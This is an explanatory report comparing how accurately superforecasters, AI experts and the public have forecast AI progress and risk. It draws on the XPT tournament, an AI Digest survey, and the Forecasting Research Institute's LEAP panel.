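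Reciprocal scoring was supposed to help with this problem, but it gives the sceptics only weak support. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of AI systems with minds, tested whether people who predicted their peers' answers well held different views. None of about 50 correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

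### Who took part, and how the organisers asked

Critics of the expert estimates say the tournament attracted experts who were already worried. The organisers recruited partly through groups working on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Williams acknowledges that the biological-risk experts were probably not representative of their field.

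Karger replies that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. Superforecasters also chose whether to take part, and three told Karger they declined because they didn't think the risks were real. The superforecasters who took part may therefore have been more worried than those who didn't.

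A more representative sample of AI researchers might not be better informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them, and we can't determine which from a survey.

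The matching criticism of superforecasters is that they didn't know enough about AI, and their benchmark forecasts support it. But the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, understood the other side's case and barely changed their estimates, so ignorance of the arguments is unlikely to be the main reason those estimates were low. According to the institute, they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and expected the world to change slowly. The expectation of slow change did badly on AI benchmarks.

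Both groups' numbers may also depend heavily on how the organisers asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers showed the same people the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some respondents were apparently choosing the lowest number shown, because when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several picked the new lowest one. As of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities and would probably shift less, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

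Karger declined to favour either group, or to assume that the truth lies between their estimates, since both could be wrong in the same direction. Before the results came in, he expected them to be muddled overall and thought the experts might do better on AI, which is roughly what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI expertise versus forecasting skill in predicting when AGI will arrive.

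Karger advises running any calculation with both groups' numbers and being wary of conclusions that change. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy (2023) called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but many of his results depended on which group's forecasts he used. Other decisions depend less on the choice of group. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

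## Does knowing machine learning make for better AI forecasts?

The Arb review included a suggestion about AI. Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might bring large gains in complex fields such as machine learning, and that AI forecasting might do better to look beyond generalists to competent machine learning professionals who are excited about forecasting. They gave this a probability of only 40%. They had three reasons:

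- Predicting scaling laws (how models improve with more computing power and data) or the emergence of new abilities takes some understanding of machine learning.
- It was unclear whether generalists really outperform experts, even in well-defined fields.
- Machine learning researchers might become less averse to forecasting projects, and the organisers could still select people for their accuracy.

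Only the point about scaling laws is an argument that knowing machine learning makes forecasts more accurate. The doubt about generalists removes an objection, and the point about researchers' attitudes describes a practical benefit.

The suggestion also conflates two claims. The first is that people who know machine learning forecast AI better than people who don't, and the second is that knowledge combined with forecasting practice beats either alone, as it seemed to on disease questions. The second is easier to believe. In a comment under the review, Leech pointed to an argument by David Manheim that superforecasting comes down to intelligence, open-mindedness and "giving a damn". That would mean many machine learning researchers could become good forecasters if they cared to.

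### A year of forecasts by AI professionals

A survey by the website AI Digest comes close to testing the suggestion. AI Digest asked people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, so the respondents were volunteers with an interest in forecasting. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

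| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

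The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and much too low on the other two. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend. Others reasoned that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. That argument requires some inside knowledge of the industry, but it pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction.

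The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, since OpenAI's share of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Other mistakes look more like a lack of forecasting practice. Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average the tasks allow, although the survey gave them the information needed to work out that limit. Two of the better-known respondents had both knowledge and practice, and both did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. But Epoch AI picked them out as notable, so their results are weak evidence about the other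 419 respondents.

The survey can't show that knowing machine learning helped, because AI Digest didn't ask a group of superforecasters the same questions. The median of 421 forecasts also benefits from averaging, as any crowd's median would. The results cover a single year of rapid progress, which should have favored anyone who habitually expects AI to advance quickly.

Even so, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored only slightly worse than those who expected them later, and the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for human-level AI. As in the XPT, a year or two of accurate forecasts does little to show whose long-run view is right.

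### Which experts?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about AI in a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy.

Many of LEAP's experts are not experts in machine learning. Respondents to the second survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report. A gap between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters therefore doesn't measure the value of knowing machine learning.

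Comparing the four kinds of expert with one another is a better test. Murphy and colleagues found that the groups' forecasts differed little. The institute counted 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons between the groups (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. If computer scientists and economists give nearly the same median forecasts, the computer scientists' technical knowledge can't be making their median much more accurate. All four groups follow AI for a living, though, so basic familiarity with it may still matter. The public expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions.

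So far LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI on benchmarks. In mid-2025 the median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 31% by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted much the same, and the public predicted 27%. The actual result was 40.7%, above the central forecasts of more than three quarters of the experts. AI Digest's mostly junior respondents had got it right further in advance. But the two groups had different starting points. LEAP showed its panel a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while many of AI Digest's respondents would have known that o3 had reached 24%.

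On such questions, LEAP asks for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The penalty for each is its distance from the outcome, multiplied by the percentile if the outcome is above the forecast, or by one minus the percentile if it is below. The median expert's central forecast of 31% would incur a penalty of 0.5 × 9.7 = 4.85 points, but the median 75th percentile, 41.3%, would incur only 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The experts had allowed for a score this high, although they thought it fairly unlikely.

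A forecast about coding proved wrong sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test was small, and a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of 15 problems, compared with three for earlier models combined, but the median expert had expected that score to take five years.

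### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The seven problems each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved at the time. Experts gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

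The breakthrough came within a year or so. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November.

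The reasons people gave in 2025 show that "expertise" can mean different things. Many sceptics stressed how hard the problems were, and one specialist wrote that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Another expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. These people could use their knowledge of mathematics to judge how difficult the task was, but not how quickly AI was improving.

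The more optimistic forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The first solution took 20 months and came from a competitor. Hassabis's estimate of the timing was still better than those of most of the panel.

The 2027 forecasts may still earn good scores. Under LEAP's rules, the answer is "No" unless the Clay Institute credibly reports by 31 December 2027 that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. The institute awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that Clay would not validate OpenAI's solution until the two years had passed,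 which means September 2028 at the earliest. LEAP's rules mention a report, not the prize itself, so an earlier "Yes" is conceivable, but "No" looks much more likely.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, spotted this in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year rule let him put the chance for 2027 at 2%. If the answer is "No", his Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. Both scores would be excellent because neither thought the development likely so soon, but a forecaster could earn such a score either by reading the rules or by doubting AI.

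The 2030 forecasts will be more informative, since Clay could approve a solution by then. Mayland gave 40%, about twice the medians of the experts (20.4%) and the superforecasters (20.5%). His forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. Mayland had no special knowledge of the mathematics or the models, but he judged which insider to believe and checked how the organisers would settle the question. The two groups' medians are only 0.1 percentage points apart, so neither outcome can show which group forecasts AI better.

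### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on some important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Several questions used a measure from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and finds the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate.

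| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |

The institute also repeated its first survey's question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters still expected a smaller impact, but the gap had halved in nine months.

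Caution about AI doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of superforecasters. In the XPT they were more sceptical than the experts and less accurate in forecasting AI benchmarks. They then raised their expectations by more than the experts did. Good forecasters should do this when progress exceeds their forecasts, but the survey can't show that this is why they changed their minds.

Even in 2025, their caution depended on the subject. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. But they expected driverless cars to provide only 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. Mayland, whose own figure was 17.3%, thought many experts gave too little weight to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city.

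Early results suggest that both groups are still too cautious about software tasks. When the survey opened, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what both groups expected for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. If the figure doubled only once a year, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, before either group's median date, and the superforecasters' median of 2028 would be the closer of the two.

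### Combining the two groups

Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, commented under the Arb review that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together as much as possible. The company also argues for using superforecasters and AI together in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, its reply to the institute's findings on when AI will beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark.

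Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a financial interest in keeping superforecasters involved, but the case for combining their forecasts with those of domain experts doesn't depend on Good Judgment's opinion. As with individual forecasters, averaging the two groups' forecasts helps only when they differ, so the gain is close to zero when the groups agree, as they did on the Millennium Prize question and do on most of LEAP's questions.

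Averaging also can't correct a mistake that both groups share. When both underestimate AI, as they did on the XPT's benchmark questions, the average is more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one. The average is still useful to someone who must act before knowing which group is closer.

Sharing information could improve forecasts more than averaging them would. Mayland suspected that some of the panel had never seen Hassabis's prediction, and others may have overlooked the two-year rule. A team with an AI specialist and a practised forecaster would be more likely to know about both, but this would help only if its members were willing to change their minds, and few participants in the XPT changed theirs.
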